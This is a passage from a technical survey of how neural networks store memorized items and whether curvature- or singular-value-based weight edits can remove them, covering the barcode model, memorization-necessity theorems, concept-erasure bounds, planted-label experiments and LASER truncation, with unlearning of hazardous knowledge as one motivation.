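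This choice doesn't depend on the entries of C. The table adds made-up values for these entries and the increase in loss from removing each pair, which is ½Cᵢⱼ²λᵢμⱼ under the K-FAC approximation.

| Pair | Curvature mass | Entry of C | Predicted loss increase if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 50 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| (1, 2) | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

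With ρ = 0.9, the edit keeps (1, 2), whose removal would barely raise the loss, and deletes (2, 1), whose removal raises it eight times as much. That would be a poor way to compress a model, and *LSVD*, a compression method, ranks components by predicted loss increase instead. The edit makes more sense for removing memorized items, because a large entry in a flat direction means that the network stored a lot in a direction that few inputs use, which is what we would expect of memorization from the averaging argument.

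However, the predicted damage is reliable only for small changes to the weights. F describes the network's behavior near its current weights, and Bernstein and colleagues point out that setting entries of C to zero can move the weights far from there. The theory therefore suggests which directions to cut but doesn't guarantee that cutting them is harmless.

### The barcode model

Bernstein and colleagues also built a linear model in which the gain from such a cut can be calculated exactly. Each example has r informative features and d "barcode" features. Each informative feature sⱼ is randomly +mⱼ or −mⱼ, where mⱼ is its strength. Its sign determines one part of the correct label, yⱼ = ±bⱼ. The barcode z is a list of d random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. It is unrelated to the label but differs for every example, so the model can use it to recognize individual examples. During training,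 each part of the label has the wrong sign with probability q.

The corrupted label equals (1 − 2q)y + ξ, where ξ is noise with mean zero and variance 4q(1 − q)bⱼ² in part j. Write Tr(Σ_ξ) for the sum of these variances. The model predicts labels as Θ_s s + Θ_z z, and least squares on n training examples finds the weights Θ_s and Θ_z. With unlimited data Θ_z would be zero, because the barcodes are unrelated to the noise. In a finite sample they are correlated by chance, and the fit uses this to reproduce some of the wrong labels:

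Θ_z = ΞΠZᵀ(ZΠZᵀ)⁻¹.

Here Z holds the training barcodes, Ξ holds the noise, and Π removes whatever the informative features can explain.

A new example has a new barcode, so the term Θ_z z adds only random error to the prediction. Its average squared size is the sum of the squared entries of Θ_z. Averaging over the noise turns that sum into Tr(Σ_ξ) times the trace of (ZΠZᵀ)⁻¹. The matrix ZΠZᵀ acts like a sum over n − r independent random barcodes, and a standard result gives the average of its inverse as the identity matrix divided by n − r − d − 1. The trace of the d × d identity is d. Deleting the barcode weights after training therefore lowers the expected squared error on correctly labeled new examples by

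ΔR = Tr(Σ_ξ) · d/(n − r − d − 1),

provided that n − r > d + 1. With n = 1,000, r = 10 and d = 300, the factor multiplying the noise is 300/689, or about 0.44. With ten times as much data it falls to about 0.03, because chance correlations shrink as the sample grows.

This calculation assumes that the editor knows which weights are barcode weights. A curvature edit has to infer it. In a linear model with squared error, curvature is just the variance of the features, so the informative directions have curvature mⱼ² and the barcode directions have curvature 1. In a finite sample, though, the measured variance of the barcode directions spreads out around 1, and a weak informative feature can get lost among them. It stands out only if

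mⱼ² > 1 + √(d/(n − r)),

which is about 1.55 for the same numbers. Below that threshold, the measured directions mix the feature with barcode noise, and a cut that removes the noise also removes part of the feature.

A weak feature can still be very useful. In this model, the sign of sⱼ determines yⱼ perfectly however small mⱼ is, because a large weight can compensate for a small mⱼ. Suppose there are ten informative features and every bⱼ is 1. The table compares the gain from deleting all the barcode weights with the approximate harm from losing one informative feature completely. Losing that feature raises the squared error in its part of the label from (2q)² to 1.

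| Wrong labels, q | Gain from deleting the barcode | Cost of losing one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.57 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 3.66 | 0.64 |

If 1% of labels are wrong, losing even one weak feature outweighs the whole benefit of the cut, but if 30% are wrong, the cut could lose five and still help overall. Bernstein and colleagues find the same pattern when they vary the size of the cut. Keeping every direction works best when few labels are wrong, and a partial cut works best when many are.

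The condition n − r > d + 1 means that the linear model has too few weights to reproduce every wrong label, unlike large networks that fit their training data perfectly. The linear model also describes memorized errors, which are always worth removing, whereas much of what a language model memorizes is true.

### When accurate prediction requires memorization

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows that a learner may have to memorize isolated examples to predict well. Feldman says a learner memorizes an example's label if it gets the label right after training on the example but would be unlikely to get it right otherwise. This definition covers any fact that a model could not have worked out from the rest of its training data, not just text it can recite.

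Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed in various settings. In a long-tailed mixture, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so many appear exactly once in a training set of n examples. Some of these make up about 1/n of all data and will probably come up again, so memorizing their labels improves accuracy on new data. Others are so rare that memorizing them hardly helps. A learner that has seen one example of each can't tell the two kinds apart, so it has to memorize both.

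His main result puts a price on failing to do so. A learner's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ for each such one-off example that it gets wrong, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. This is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, where the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. There τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are one-offs. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of roughly 15%.

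The bound applies to edited models too, because training followed by an edit is a way of learning from data. It also suggests that the edit would hurt performance on rare but useful subpopulations. One-off examples from these subpopulations look like one-off errors to the learner, and the two probably look alike in the averaged Fisher information, since few inputs use either. Feldman makes a similar point about compression and privacy methods that limit memorization, which can disproportionately reduce accuracy on rare subgroups. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of them, so removing them may hurt that ability too.

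In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove that accurate learners may even have to store details that are useless for the task. In one of their tasks, each example is a string of d bits from one of many clusters, and the learner has to name the cluster of a new string. Each cluster fixes the values of some positions, and the rest are random.

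Suppose d = 1,000 and each cluster fixes 100 positions. A learner that has seen one string from a cluster can't tell which 100 bits matter. If it stores the whole string, a new string from the same cluster will match it in about 100 + 450 = 550 places and an unrelated string in about 500, a gap of about three standard deviations. If it stores only a random half of the bits, the expected matches are 275 and 250, and the gap shrinks to a little over two standard deviations. Storing the 900 irrelevant bits improves accuracy because the learner can't separate them from the 100 that matter.

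The general theorem says that for some tasks, any learner close to the best possible accuracy must satisfy

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd),

where X is the training set, M is the trained model and P is the true distribution of the data. In words, even someone who already knew everything general about the data could learn a fixed fraction of the nd bits of the training set by inspecting the model. One of these tasks is a simplified version of predicting the next symbol in a text, and for that task the model must store some examples almost completely.

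These results assume that subpopulations are independent of one another, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear whether the results showing that memorization is necessary apply to more typical datasets. The need to memorize declines with more data. In some of Brown and colleagues' tasks, a far smaller model would suffice if the learner had enough examples to determine which details matter.

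Both results are stronger evidence against de-memorization than against unlearning. They quantify the harm from losing rare items in bulk, but a developer removing virology wants the model to get worse at virology. Neither theorem rules out deleting one small body of knowledge and keeping everything else. Whether that is possible depends on how much that knowledge overlaps with related knowledge.

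### A limit on erasing entangled concepts

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how cleanly an edit can erase a concept such as "horse" from a text-to-image diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing noise. The paper represents a concept as the region containing all the activations, at one layer and one denoising step, that lead to pictures of it. The entanglement κ is the fraction of the target's region that overlaps the regions of other concepts, after widening every region by a small margin. The paper estimates κ at 0.81 for horses, which overlap with ponies and donkeys, and 0.27 for castles.

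Let ε be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target, and let γ be how far the edit moves the activations for other concepts on average. The bound is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L,

where L limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as activations move. The proof has three steps. A prompt that used to produce a horse must now do so with probability at most ε, so its activation has to move by at least (1 − ε)/L. A fraction κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, so prompts for those concepts that land in the overlap must move just as far. Multiplying the two gives the average. With their estimate L ≈ 0.174 and ε = 0.05, every horse activation has to move by about 5.5, and γ is at least 4.4 for horses and 1.5 for castles.

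If the bound holds, no choice of spectrum can avoid it, since the proof doesn't depend on how the edit changes the weights. But the proof relies on strong assumptions. One is that at least a fraction κ of prompts for other concepts land in the overlap, even though κ is defined as a fraction of the target's region. Suppose the horse region has volume 10, the other regions have a combined volume of 10,000, and the overlap has volume 8. Then κ is 0.8, but if activations are spread evenly, only 0.08% of the other prompts land in the overlap. Wang and colleagues' measurements show this problem. STEREO, an aggressive erasure method, moved activations for concepts close to "horse" by about 9.0 on average but those for unrelated concepts by only 2.1. An average over everything the model can draw would be close to 2.1, below the 4.4 that the formula requires at ε = 0.05.

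The proof also assumes that a donkey prompt near the horse region must move as far as a horse prompt. But the donkey prompt may never have produced a horse, so erasing horses does not by itself require it to move. Wang and colleagues justify this step by assuming that the edit's effect varies continuously, which doesn't guarantee an equally large movement. Also, γ measures how far activations move, which may or may not damage the generated image.

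The experiments support the general idea better than the proof supports the exact inequality. None of 13 erasure methods averaged above 90% on removing the target while keeping more than 80% of the original accuracy on neighboring concepts. STEREO kept 32% of that accuracy on concepts near "castle" but only 2% on concepts near "dog", the most entangled of the five main targets. Wang and colleagues tested only everyday objects as targets, not harmful content.

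To apply the bound to a language model, we would need a layer where activations for, say, dangerous virology form a measurable region, and a reliable way to judge whether an answer contains the dangerous knowledge. The probability of such an answer would also have to change smoothly with the activations at that layer. An edit to later layers could stop the answers without changing those activations, and then no value of L would work. A substantial share of ordinary prompts about neighboring subjects would also have to fall in the overlap.

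Nobody appears to have shown that these conditions hold in a language model, but there is evidence that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging to other knowledge there too. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models that differed in how much their representations of biology overlapped with those of other subjects. For the same amount of forgetting, two of three unlearning methods did about four times as much damage to other knowledge in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones.

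## Experiments on small models made to memorize known items

It's hard to tell whether an edit has removed memorized items from a pretrained language model, because nobody has a full list of what the model memorized. Researchers get around this by training smaller models on data that includes planted items, which no general rule can predict. The usual method is to give some training images random labels. If a network answers "truck" for a photograph of a cat that was labeled "truck" in training, but "cat" for other cats, it must have memorized that label.

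After an edit, the experimenter can measure how often the network still gives the planted labels, how often it gives the true labels for the same images, and how accurate it is on new images. The true-label score is the most informative because an edit that wrecked the network would also erase the planted labels, but the network would then fail to give the true labels.

### Mislabeled photographs in a vision transformer

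Merullo and colleagues trained an image-recognition transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet and gave 10% of the training images random labels. They then applied their curvature edit to the MLP matrices in the first and last of its twelve layers, keeping 75% of the curvature mass. For comparison, they truncated the same layers by singular value, keeping 5%.

| | Planted labels given | True labels given for the same images | Accuracy on new images |
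|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD truncation | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

Both edits removed the planted labels equally well, but they differed in what else they preserved. The equal removal is a little surprising, because this network's singular directions did not clearly separate memorized images from correctly labeled ones. In contrast, the top tenth of curvature directions at the last layer responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labeled images as to memorized ones. Memorized random labels may be so fragile that many kinds of large cuts to the weights destroy them.

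The removal was not quite complete. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a network with no trace of the planted labels would give them by chance about 0.1% of the time, well below the 3.5% observed. Such a network should also classify the mislabeled images about as accurately as new ones, but the edited network scored 66.5% on the mislabeled images and 71.7% on new ones.

The most striking result is the rise in accuracy on new images. The same design trained without random labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the random labels. Goodfire describes this as a form of regularization, meaning that the edit removes structure the network had overfitted to its training data. But the planted labels were all false, and a network is better off without false labels, so the result doesn't show how much harm comes from deleting memorized information that is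 true. Applying the same edit to the network trained on clean labels would give some idea of that harm, but Merullo and colleagues don't report doing so.

The separation also depends on weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. Merullo and colleagues trained versions of the network with different amounts of it. More weight decay generally produced a sharper split between curvature directions that respond to memorized images and those that respond to clean ones, with a jump at around 0.3, the setting in their main experiment. A network trained with less weight decay might be harder to edit this way.

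### Why the true labels come back

Several experiments suggest that networks keep computing the right answer even after they have memorized a wrong one. In one, the network recovered the true labels of mislabeled images. It was never trained on those labels, so it must have computed them from the general rule.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong answers. Early in training, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the mislabeled sums, and it began to memorize the wrong answers only later. Once it had, the researchers applied the model's output stage to its intermediate activations. At one middle layer, this gave the correct digit for about half of the memorized sums and the wrong one for about 10%. By the last layer, the wrong digit had replaced the correct one for almost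 all of these sums.

In a second task, the model had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", which requires identifying the mentor first. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the activations, the model became worse at recalling wrong answers it had memorized, even though a memorized answer to the whole question doesn't require knowing the mentor. Its correct answers suffered more. The memorized answers therefore relied on the general mechanism, which helps explain why an edit can remove the memory and leave the rule, but also means that the two share parts of the network.

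Image classifiers also retain the rule. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks on partly shuffled labels, then classified new images by comparing a layer's activations with those typical of each class. With one exception, every network had at least one layer where this method was much more accurate than the network's own output, even though the researchers had used the corrupted labels to define the classes.

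The cleanest separation comes from splitting the weights of arithmetic networks by frequency. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, where the sum wraps around to zero after 112. Each hidden unit has a list of 113 weights for the first number, another for the second number and a third for the answer. They took the Fourier transform of each list and kept only one frequency per unit, the strongest in the answer weights. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network was almost perfectly accurate on new sums. A network built from the discarded frequencies mostly reproduced the wrong labels.

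This transform avoids the renumbering problem that affects frequency filters on language-model weights. It runs along the numbers 0 to 112, which have a natural order, so renumbering the hidden units doesn't affect the result. It also keeps the strongest frequency in each unit, whether high or low. Liu and Lu knew to look for one dominant wave per unit because mathematicians had already solved a closely related network exactly. When they instead divided the network by whole units, without using that knowledge, accuracy improved less, which suggests that the same units carry both the rule and the errors. No comparable solution exists for virology, so someone editing the weights wouldn't know which pattern to keep.

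### Noise images and the choice of layer

Bernstein and colleagues ran a similar test on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They computed the Fisher information of each layer exactly, so their results don't depend on K-FAC. They added 500 images of random noise, 1% of the training set. Each noise image had the average brightness and variation of one class and the label of another class chosen independently, so the network could get the label right only by memorizing the image. They trained the network until it classified every training image correctly, then kept only the k highest-curvature directions in one layer at a time.

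In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on photographs, both old and new. The standard ResNet-20 has 432 weights in that layer, so this is roughly a tenth of the directions. Accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% before the edit to under 30%, while random guessing would give 10%.

In the last layer, no value of k separated the photographs from the noise images. Accuracy on both rose together as Bernstein and colleagues kept more directions, and keeping about the top 5% preserved nearly all of it. They conclude that the network's representations of the two kinds of image have merged by this layer. For example, if earlier layers have already given a noise image labeled "frog" a representation similar to that of a frog photograph, the last layer can process both in the same way, so it has nothing specific to the noise image that a cut could remove.

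This seems to conflict with *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021), which found that memorization happens mostly in later layers. In networks trained on photographs with shuffled labels, early layers still grouped the images by their true class, while later layers regrouped them by the shuffled label. Resetting the weights of the last few layers to their values from earlier in training restored much of the lost accuracy.

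The difference probably comes from what the networks had to memorize. Even the first layer can respond differently to a noise image, because it looks unlike any photograph, whereas a mislabeled cat looks like other cats, so the network has to treat it as an exception in a later layer. But the vision transformer had to memorize mislabeled photographs, and editing its first and last layers together still worked best. Nobody has a rule for choosing the layer in advance, and Merullo and colleagues found theirs by trial and error.

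### The data used to measure curvature

Bernstein and colleagues also trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. They computed the Fisher information twice, once using only images with correct labels and once using a sample of the full training set.

Using the clean sample or the full sample made little difference in the first layer. With both, the top directions favored the correctly labeled images, and the network gave mislabeled images their true labels at a rate well above chance, although it had not completely forgotten the planted labels. The choice of sample mattered a lot in the third-to-last layer. With the clean sample, accuracy on new images approached its maximum while the network still failed to reproduce many of the planted labels. With the full sample, accuracy on new images and recall of the planted labels rose much closer together. Editing all the layers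 at once separated the two only with the clean sample.

The Fisher calculation does not use the training labels, so a "clean" sample is just one without the mislabeled images. Including those images raises the measured curvature of the directions the network uses to memorize them, so the edit is more likely to keep those directions.

This weakens the claim that a curvature edit needs no information about what to remove. Computing a clean Fisher requires knowing which labels are wrong, or at least having a set of trusted examples. This requirement may not be very strict, since Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on 10,000 ImageNet training images, apparently without filtering out the mislabeled ones, and still got a good separation.

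It may also be possible to find trusted examples automatically. In *SAP*, Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2024) assume that the training images with the lowest loss probably have correct labels. They use the SVD to find the main directions in the network's activations on 1,000 of these images, then weaken the parts of the weights that respond to other directions. On CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the labels wrong, this raised a larger ResNet's test accuracy from 79.5% to 85.5%. Retraining without the mislabeled images reached 92.5%.

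For a language model, the equivalent would be to leave virology out of the text used to measure curvature. That should lower the ranking of directions used only for virology. It would also lower the ranking of directions used only for other subjects missing from the text, so a developer would need to include everything worth keeping, in roughly the right amounts.

### Memorized tasks in a small transformer

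The planted item can also be more abstract than an image. Bernstein and colleagues trained a three-block transformer on sequences of pairs (x, y), where x is a list of five numbers and y = w·x is a weighted sum of them. The vector w stays the same within a sequence but differs between sequences, and the input does not include it. To predict the last y, the model has to infer w from the earlier pairs. This is a simple form of in-context learning (learning from the prompt without changing the model's own weights).

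During training, w always came from a fixed set of M possibilities. The model could learn to estimate any w from the pairs, or it could memorize the M possibilities and work out which one applied. When M is small, the model learns the general method first and then shifts to memorization. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) explains this shift as a trade-off between loss and complexity that changes over training. The general method is simpler, but memorizing the set gives a lower loss on the training tasks. Because of this shift, performance on new values of w improves at first and then gets worse.

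Bernstein and colleagues took a model that had gone through this shift and kept only the top curvature directions in one component at a time. In the second block's MLP, the cut made the model worse on the memorized tasks and better on new ones, closing about half the gap to the best model they could get by stopping training early. In every other component, including the second block's attention layer, all cuts hurt performance on both kinds of task, so only one of the six attention and MLP layers could be edited usefully.

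This is good evidence that a cut can uncover a general ability that memorization had hidden, without retraining. But it may be an unusually favorable case. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) found that the memorizing and generalizing parts of a similar small transformer are largely independent. In the addition and mentor experiments, by contrast, memory relied on the general mechanism.

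### Deleting one item at a time

All of these edits affect many memorized items at once. Bernstein and colleagues also tried to delete single images, which requires reversing the procedure. Since a memorized image has high curvature in its own Fisher information, they computed the Fisher information for one image and removed the directions of highest curvature from the weights.

This partly worked. Noise images were more likely than photographs to lose their labels, and a mislabeled photograph returned to its true label more often than it kept the planted one. The side effects on other images depended on the kind of item removed. Removing nine directions computed from a single noise image lowered accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy stayed at 100% on training photographs and fell from 84.3% to 83.4% on new ones. After the same removal for a mislabeled photograph,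 the network still gave the planted labels for 99.8% of the mislabeled images.

The noise images evidently share directions, so deleting one direction damages many images. The participation ratio, which measures how widely the training images use a direction, also suggests sharing. In the first layer, it fell only about tenfold from the top of the spectrum to the bottom, so the low-curvature directions are less widely used but still serve more than one image each. The drop would be thousands of times larger if each bottom direction served a single image and the top ones served most of the training set.

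Single-image deletion is closer to unlearning than the bulk edit is, but it requires already having the exact image to delete. Deleting even one image lowered accuracy on new images by about a percentage point. Bernstein and colleagues measured one deletion at a time, so it isn't clear how quickly accuracy would fall over thousands of deletions.

### From random labels to real knowledge

Random labels are close to a best case for separation because they are unrelated to the task. Knowledge of how to enhance a virus depends on the same genetics and cell biology that a model needs to explain a vaccine, so removing it cleanly is a different problem from removing a memorized wrong label, such as "truck" for one picture of a cat.

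Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, planted two kinds of text in small language models to compare how easily each could be removed. In one version, they attached strings of random tokens to 100 children's stories and repeated them 128 times in the training data. In the other, they repeated 100 ordinary stories the same number of times. They then used two methods to find the neurons that stored the repeated text, and switched those neurons off. The random strings were easier to remove. With the ordinary stories, both methods damaged the model's general performance more, and one of them, which had worked very well on random strings, also removed less of the memorized text.

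They also prove, for a simplified linear model, that gradient descent tends to store a memorized item using features that already serve general purposes, even when separate features are available. These experiments switched off neurons rather than cutting spectral directions, so a curvature edit might do better. But the results give a direct reason to expect that removal will work less well on natural text than on random labels.

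*Hubble* (2025) makes a more realistic test possible. It is a suite of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained with and without planted book passages, biographies and test questions. Some of the models were trained on many different wordings of each biography. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained this way could supply personal details from a name alone more accurately than one trained on exact copies. Its knowledge was less tied to any one string, which makes it more like the knowledge a biosecurity team would want to remove. The models trained without the planted text would give relearning tests the baseline they usually lack.

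Bernstein and colleagues write that their edit "does not support fine-grained deletion of information required for unlearning", and they warn that the separation between layers may be quite different in larger models. They also expect other kinds of memorization to behave differently, especially when the content is semantic or spread across many examples, as hazardous knowledge is.

They are more hopeful about the long run and see their results as support for the possibility of "intelligent yet ignorant" models, which can reason but lack particular information. The in-context experiment is the best evidence for this, because the edited model got better at solving new problems as it forgot old ones. But in the bulk edits, the choice of layer, the curvature sample and the size of the cut determined what the model forgot. Nobody could delete one chosen memorized task and keep the others.

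## Singular values: descriptive studies and truncation of pretrained language models

Researchers who study the singular values of a pretrained language model have no planted items to follow, so they compare the model's weight matrices with random ones to see what training added, or remove some of the singular components to see what the model can no longer do.

### Trained matrices and random ones

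Training starts from random weights, and random matrix theory predicts their singular values. Take a large matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at most n, and let its entries be independent with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The Marchenko–Pastur law then puts nearly all the singular values between

s√n(1 − √(m/n)) and s√n(1 + √(m/n)).

For example, with m = 1,000, n = 4,000 and s = 0.02, the range is 0.63 to 1.90. A singular value outside this range is a sign that training changed the matrix in the corresponding direction.

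Staats and colleagues compared the singular values of weight matrices in Pythia, Llama 3.1 8B and BERT with this law. The query, key and value matrices, which determine how strongly tokens attend to one another and what information passes between them, had many singular values above the predicted range. Those of the attention-output matrices were mostly within it. Some MLP matrices had singular values both above and below the range.

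The values below the range also seem to reflect learning. For each singular direction, Staats and colleagues looked for the best match among the main directions of the activations entering the matrix. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, directions at both ends of the spectrum matched with an overlap above 0.5, and directions in the middle matched much less well. (In a space of 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction would be a little over 0.1.)

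Whether a small singular value is informative depends on the matrix's shape. In a square matrix, the initial singular values range down to zero, so many directions start out weak, and finding them weak later is not evidence that training weakened them. In the 1,000 × 4,000 example, every direction starts at about 0.63 or higher, so a value of 0.2 means that training weakened that direction. In Pythia, the strongest directions lined up with the activations within the first 1,000 training updates, while the weakest did so only late in pretraining.

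A singular value inside the random range is not necessarily dispensable, either. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, and it reached 46% accuracy. Removing 80% of the total singular-value strength from those two layers reduced accuracy to chance. The same removal in a version with all layers trained lowered accuracy only from 53.5% to about 50%. The later layers of the frozen network had learned to rely on the random layers' output.

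### How the spectrum changes during training

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, recorded the singular values of four kinds of network throughout training: an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a small language model. In all four, the largest singular values grew fastest. To summarize this, they used the effective rank,

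−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ,

which is high when many directions have similar strength and low when a few dominate. Four singular values of 1 give 1.39, while the values 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.17. Effective rank fell during training in nearly every matrix, and stronger weight decay made it fall further.

They also deleted half of the pieces from every matrix except the final layer's, without retraining. Deleting the weaker half left the loss close to that of the full model, even though small errors in many layers could have added up. But the loss is an average over all the data, so a model could lose thousands of facts that each matter for one token in a million with little change in the loss.

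The evidence most relevant to memorization comes from training a small network on CIFAR-10 photographs, once with true labels and once with random ones. Both networks fitted their labels perfectly, but the middle layers had a much higher effective rank when the labels were random. Memorizing unrelated items apparently takes more directions than learning shared classes. But because this compares two separate networks, it doesn't show that a network which has learned both rules and exceptions keeps the exceptions in its weak directions. Anyone editing weights to remove the exceptions would need that to be true.

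Generalization also does not always coincide with low rank. In grokking, a small network fits its training data early and then, much later, suddenly starts to answer new examples correctly. Yunis and colleagues found that this jump coincided with a fall in effective rank, though they caution that high-rank networks might generalize too. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports that writing one weight matrix as a product of two, without limiting its rank, made networks generalize seven to eight times sooner on three tasks. Their effective rank was highest when generalization began and fell only afterwards.

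*From Spikes to Heavy Tails* notes that a long tail of large singular values goes along with good generalization in large networks, but that theory does not yet explain why the tail appears. Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, derive such a tail from equations for the random fluctuations of gradient descent. Like the work above, neither result shows which pieces of a matrix hold which knowledge, because finding that out requires removing a piece and testing the model.

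### LASER: truncating one matrix

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, December 2023) introduced LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), the best-known test of this kind. LASER replaces a chosen weight matrix with its low-rank truncation and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Its three settings are the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the maximum rank to keep. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest accuracy.

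Their main test used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on CounterFact, a set of facts such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux (French), each with several wordings. The model got a question right if the first token it predicted was the answer. Cutting the MLP input matrix in the last layer to 1% of its maximum rank raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1%, the best result from truncating a single matrix. Among the questions the model had already answered correctly, the share for which it got every wording right rose by about 24.8 percentage points.

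Truncation only slightly worsened general prediction. On text like GPT-J's training data, truncating MLP input matrices raised perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, from 4.8 to 5.0. Truncating MLP output matrices raised it to 4.9. Truncation did harm in the early MLP layers but began to help from about layer 20 of 28. Heavy truncation of the attention matrices did little harm but also brought little improvement. Truncating several layers, chosen one after another, raised accuracy on held-out questions to 29.2%.

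GPT-J's training text is public, so Sharma and colleagues could count how many documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of each question. The largest gains from truncation came on facts that appear rarely in that text. Deleting 99% of a matrix's directions made some of these facts easier to retrieve, which counts against the idea that weak singular directions hold rarely used knowledge. If they did, the deletion should have hurt rare facts first.

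Sharma and colleagues then ran the model with only the deleted pieces in the matrix to see what those pieces had been doing. They used questions that the model had answered correctly only after truncation. The model answered either with common words such as "the" and "of" or with a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language. They suggest that the strong and weak pieces favor different answers, which cancel out and leave a generic word as the most likely output.

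Other experiments by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the singular-value ordering does not explain all of the accuracy gain. Zeroing the smallest individual weights in late MLP layers, without SVD, improved accuracy by a similar amount. This edit may overlap with truncating singular values, since Yunis and colleagues found that removing small weights from an image classifier mostly preserves its strongest singular directions. But Sharma and colleagues also found that deleting a late layer completely could give higher accuracy than leaving it intact, though truncating it worked better still. Part of the gain therefore comes from reducing a late layer's contribution, regardless of which components remain.

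### Common word associations

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, offer an explanation for the generic words. They argue that MLP (feed-forward) layers learn common associations, such as "the" after "in", which compete with the answer that attention derives from the rest of the prompt.

They tested this with a small artificial task. Each training sequence was 256 characters long and mostly followed the letter statistics of Shakespeare. One character was the trigger. For each sequence, the researchers picked a correct answer at random. After every trigger, they placed either that answer or a noise symbol, with equal probability, and they used the same noise symbol in every sequence. Each sequence ended with the trigger, and the model had to predict what came next.

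Suppose the trigger is k, the answer in this sequence is m, and the noise symbol is #. The sequence will contain "km" in some places and "k#" in others. The model can find m only by looking back through the sequence, but it can learn "# follows k" as a fixed rule that applies in every sequence.

A two-layer transformer first learned the habit of predicting the noise symbol after the trigger, and only later learned to find the correct answer. The method for finding the answer was stored in attention, where the second layer focused on places where the answer followed the trigger and ignored those where the noise symbol did. The full model gave the noise symbol a probability of about 0.5, matching its training data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second MLP, which had stored the habit, the probability of the correct answer rose to about 0.98.

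They also calculated the effect of the first gradient descent step in a simplified version of the model. If α is the noise rate and N the number of ordinary characters, the MLP's tendency to predict the noise symbol grows in proportion to α, while attention's grows in proportion to α/N. The MLP is trained on the trigger paired directly with the noise symbol, whereas attention at first averages over the entire sequence, which dilutes the signal. The experiment used 65 characters, so with equal learning rates, attention's signal is 65 times weaker. The MLP therefore learns to predict the noise symbol early. According to the calculation, training then favors attention that concentrates on the correct answers.

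This part of the explanation is about which layer stores the habit. Singular values matter when the model has no MLP, because a single matrix then has to store both the habit and the answers. Chen and colleagues prove that, with two possible answers, the noise ends up in the weaker of the two singular directions. The hypothetical scores below illustrate this for a model trained on answers that are 30% noise.

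| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Noise symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context points to answer 1 | 4.42 | −8.00 | 3.58 |
| Context points to answer 2 | −8.00 | 4.42 | 3.58 |

The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total, which gives 70% to the correct answer and 30% to the noise symbol. The table of scores is the sum of two pieces, with singular values 12.4 and 6.2. The stronger piece adds 6.21 to the correct answer's score and subtracts 6.21 from the wrong one's. In both rows, the weaker piece subtracts 1.79 from each answer's score and adds 3.58 to the noise symbol's. Without the weaker piece, the scores in the first row are 6.21, −6.21 and 0, and the correct answer gets 99.8%.

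The weak direction here holds what the two contexts share, and the strong direction holds how they differ. If general structure always had large singular values, the reverse would be true. Truncating this model removes a widely used pattern and keeps the specific associations.

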